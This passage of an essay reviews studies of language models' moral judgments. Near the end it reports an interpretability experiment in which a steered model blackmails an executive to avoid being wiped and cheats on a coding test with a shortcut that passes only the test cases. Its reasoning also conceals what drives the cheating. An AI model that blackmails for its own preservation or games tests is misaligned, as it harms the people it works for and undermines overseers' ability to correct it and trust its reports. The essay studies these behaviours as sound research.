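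Newer models weren't reliably less biased. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased in the ordinary test, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it favored whichever option agreed with the question, with a bias of 0.42. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned at length, but several larger ones when it didn't.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that models' moral choices could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that researchers could no longer rely on earlier findings about models' moral judgments. That is reasonable for studies that asked each question in only one way, but Huang's results suggest that careful questioning can avoid this problem. When the models in Huang's study wrote freely about what they would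 do, they committed to one side in 97.5% of about 23,000 responses. Their positions also agreed closely with the ratings they gave on numerical scales (a typical correlation of 0.87).

### Neither utilitarian nor deontological

Early studies gave a fairly simple picture of models' preferences. The Greatest Good Benchmark (Marraffini et al., 2024) tested 15 models with questions based on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Most favored impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm, nearly the reverse of what we would expect from a callous person.

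*Right vs. Right* (2024) tested how readily models changed their choices in response to consequences. After a model chose an action, the researchers added bad consequences to that action and good ones to the alternative. Larger and more advanced models changed their choices less often, which the paper interprets as a leaning toward deontology. But the test measures stubbornness as much as deontology, because a model that always told the truth and a model that always favored mercy would both look deontological if neither changed its choice.

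In more recent studies, models' answers varied with the dilemma. Answers from all of Huang's models ranged from strongly favoring the greater good to strongly favoring the moral rule, and the models' answers mostly matched on which dilemmas justified breaking the rule. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) similarly found that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet switched between utilitarian and deontological responses across 12 scenarios. Four scenarios were versions of a story, built on the CNI model, about whether a hospital director should take his son off a ventilator or move him to another hospital.

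Barabadi and colleagues compared the models with 1,675 Iranians who had answered the same dilemmas in earlier studies, some in Persian and some in a foreign language. People tend to give more utilitarian responses in a foreign language, possibly because its words provoke less emotion. If a lack of emotion made an agent utilitarian, we might expect chatbots to be even more utilitarian than people answering in a foreign language. The models' mixed answers don't fit this expectation, but a study of two models and 12 scenarios can't show much about models in general.

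Models' answers also don't clearly resemble either the quick intuition (System 1) or the slower reasoning (System 2) of dual-process theory. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared several models with two sets of human votes, labeled System 1 and System 2. The models agreed with the System 1 votes in 62% to 88% of dilemmas, and with the System 2 votes about as often. When the dilemmas spelled out the consequences, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 77% of the System 1 votes and 78% of the System 2 votes. Adding the consequences changed between 3% and 27% of a model's decisions, so most of its answers depended on the dilemma itself.

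### Groups of models

People often become more willing to accept a sacrifice after discussing it with others. Rokosz and colleagues used the CNI model to compare individuals with groups and found that groups were more sensitive to consequences, but no less sensitive to norms and no more inclined to act. This seems to count against the explanation that company reduces stress and negative emotions, which would fit the brake claim well.

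In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) looked for the same shift in six models, including GPT-4.1. They had two or three copies of a model discuss a dilemma for six rounds and try to agree. Each copy rated how acceptable the action was from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of the same model working alone.

In personal dilemmas, discussion raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80%. If a model on its own had an even chance of rating a sacrifice at 5 or above, a group would do so about 64% of the time. All six models shifted in this direction, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Ratings in impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly.

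In people, a change confined to personal dilemmas would look like a weakened aversion to causing harm. The models presumably had no stress for company to relieve, so the same pattern can appear without stress relief. An argument about numbers may do better in a discussion because it is easier to state and build on than a reluctance to push someone. However, Keshmirian and colleagues did not find that the features of arguments that make people more utilitarian explained the models' shift.

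The researchers' attempt to explain the shift with the CNI scenarios was inconclusive. Across all six models, ratings rose significantly only where acting would both respect the norm and produce the better outcome. They took this as greater sensitivity to consequences (a higher C), but a greater willingness to act (a lower I) would have the same effect. For example, a model with a C of 0.40, an N of 0.50 and an I of 0.60 would act in such a case 82% of the time. Either raising C to 0.50 or lowering I to 0.50 would increase this to 85%.

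The results from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale are also unclear. The paper's text reports that groups scored higher on impartial beneficence, but its separate figures for each model show those scores falling or staying about the same, while acceptance of instrumental harm rose in five of the six models. If those figures are right, discussion made most models more accepting of harm without increasing their concern for everyone's welfare. That change would be worrying in a group of agents running a hospital, and testing a single model on its own would not reveal it.

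### What people expect from an artificial adviser

Most people seem to assume that a machine without feelings will choose whatever produces the best overall outcome. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, studied this in four experiments with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read advice from either human or artificial advisers for or against sacrificing one person to save others.

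People trusted the artificial advisers less than the human ones, and they were particularly wary of utilitarian advice from either. They also expected an artificial adviser to make utilitarian decisions. Even people who agreed with an artificial adviser's advice thought they were more likely to disagree with it in future than with a human one.

The expectation doesn't describe chatbots very well, although it fits the brake claim. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested were more reluctant to act than people, and later ones gave answers that varied with the dilemma. People's distrust may help explain the caution, because a company that trains its chatbot on answers people like has a reason to keep it from sounding like someone who would push a man off a bridge. This is a guess, but it would give the chatbot's restraint a cause similar to the concern for reputation that might explain some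 human refusals.

People can be influenced by an adviser they distrust. Myers and Everett describe an experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which people read advice that ChatGPT wrote about the footbridge case. Their own judgments of the push depended on which side the advice took, and it made no difference whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a person.

### From answers to conduct

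A model that writes "I would not push him" hasn't had to stop itself from pushing anyone. Its answer may not even follow from its own assessment of the facts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes models that correctly stated which side in a conflict faced the greater physical harm, then chose to protect the other side. The paper notes that this isn't necessarily a mistake, since it can be reasonable to protect a living creature before property. But researchers can't infer what a model will choose from its ability to compare outcomes.

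Models increasingly work as agents that send emails and write software, so researchers can observe what they do as well as what they say. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, changed a model's internal activity and observed how its behavior changed.

The researchers first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This left a pattern of activity, or vector, for each emotion. The "afraid" vector, for example, is the activity that distinguishes stories about fear from the rest. The vectors also responded to situations that never named the emotion, and they tracked meaning rather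 than particular words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the vectors' activity changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

The researchers then steered the model by strengthening or weakening a vector while it worked. To test the effect on stated preferences first, they had the model choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity a score like a chess rating. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the usual chess formula, an activity that had been chosen half the time against a given alternative would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" strengthened and about 15% with "hostile".

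Steering also affected harmful behavior. In one test, the model acted as a company's email assistant. The emails showed that an executive was about to wipe the model and was having an affair. In another, the model had to write a program that added up lists of numbers impossibly fast. It could pass only by cheating with a shortcut that worked on the test lists but would give wrong answers on others.

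| Change to the model's internal activity | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the program |
|---|---|---|
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Without steering, the model cheated on this program 30% of the time. The effects are impressive because the changes in the table were small, about 5% of the typical size of the model's internal activity. They are also better evidence of cause than a correlation between people's feelings and their choices. But a vector taken from stories about desperate people may also represent other ideas, such as having run out of options, which could by itself make blackmail more likely.

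The "nervous" vector comes closest to acting as a brake. When the researchers weakened it, the model blackmailed the executive more often and expressed few moral reservations. In one of these runs, it reasoned that "using leverage to achieve good outcomes is strategic excellence". Without steering, the model usually expressed some concern about the ethics of blackmail, even when it went ahead.

The model's blackmail was selfish, whatever it wrote about good outcomes, because it was trying to avoid being wiped. Hare worried about this kind of self-serving reasoning in people. The experiment therefore suggests that something like nervousness can restrain harmful conduct in a model, but not that it restrains utilitarian conduct. To test whether it does, researchers would need to weaken the same vector while the model decides whether to harm one person to save several, and also while it considers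 harm that helps nobody.

Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the results don't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Strengthening "angry" slightly made blackmail more common, but strengthening it a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its only leverage. Removing an emotion from this model could therefore make it safer or more dangerous, depending on the emotion, and the same may be true of soldiers.

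The experiments also give a reason not to rely on what a model says about itself. When the researchers strengthened "desperate", the model cheated on the program, but its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. The unsteered model sometimes blackmailed the executive despite its ethical concerns, much as the vmPFC patients knew social rules but didn't always follow them.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that they influence the model's behavior roughly as an emotion would influence a person's. They stress that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. The same vectors are active when the model processes a story about someone else's fear, and the researchers found no lasting internal state that belonged to the assistant. They compare the model to an author writing a character. A novelist can make a character too nervous to commit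 a crime without being nervous herself, but when the character is an assistant with access to a company's email, its nervousness can stop the model from sending a real message. The steering experiments would give the same results whether or not the model felt anything.
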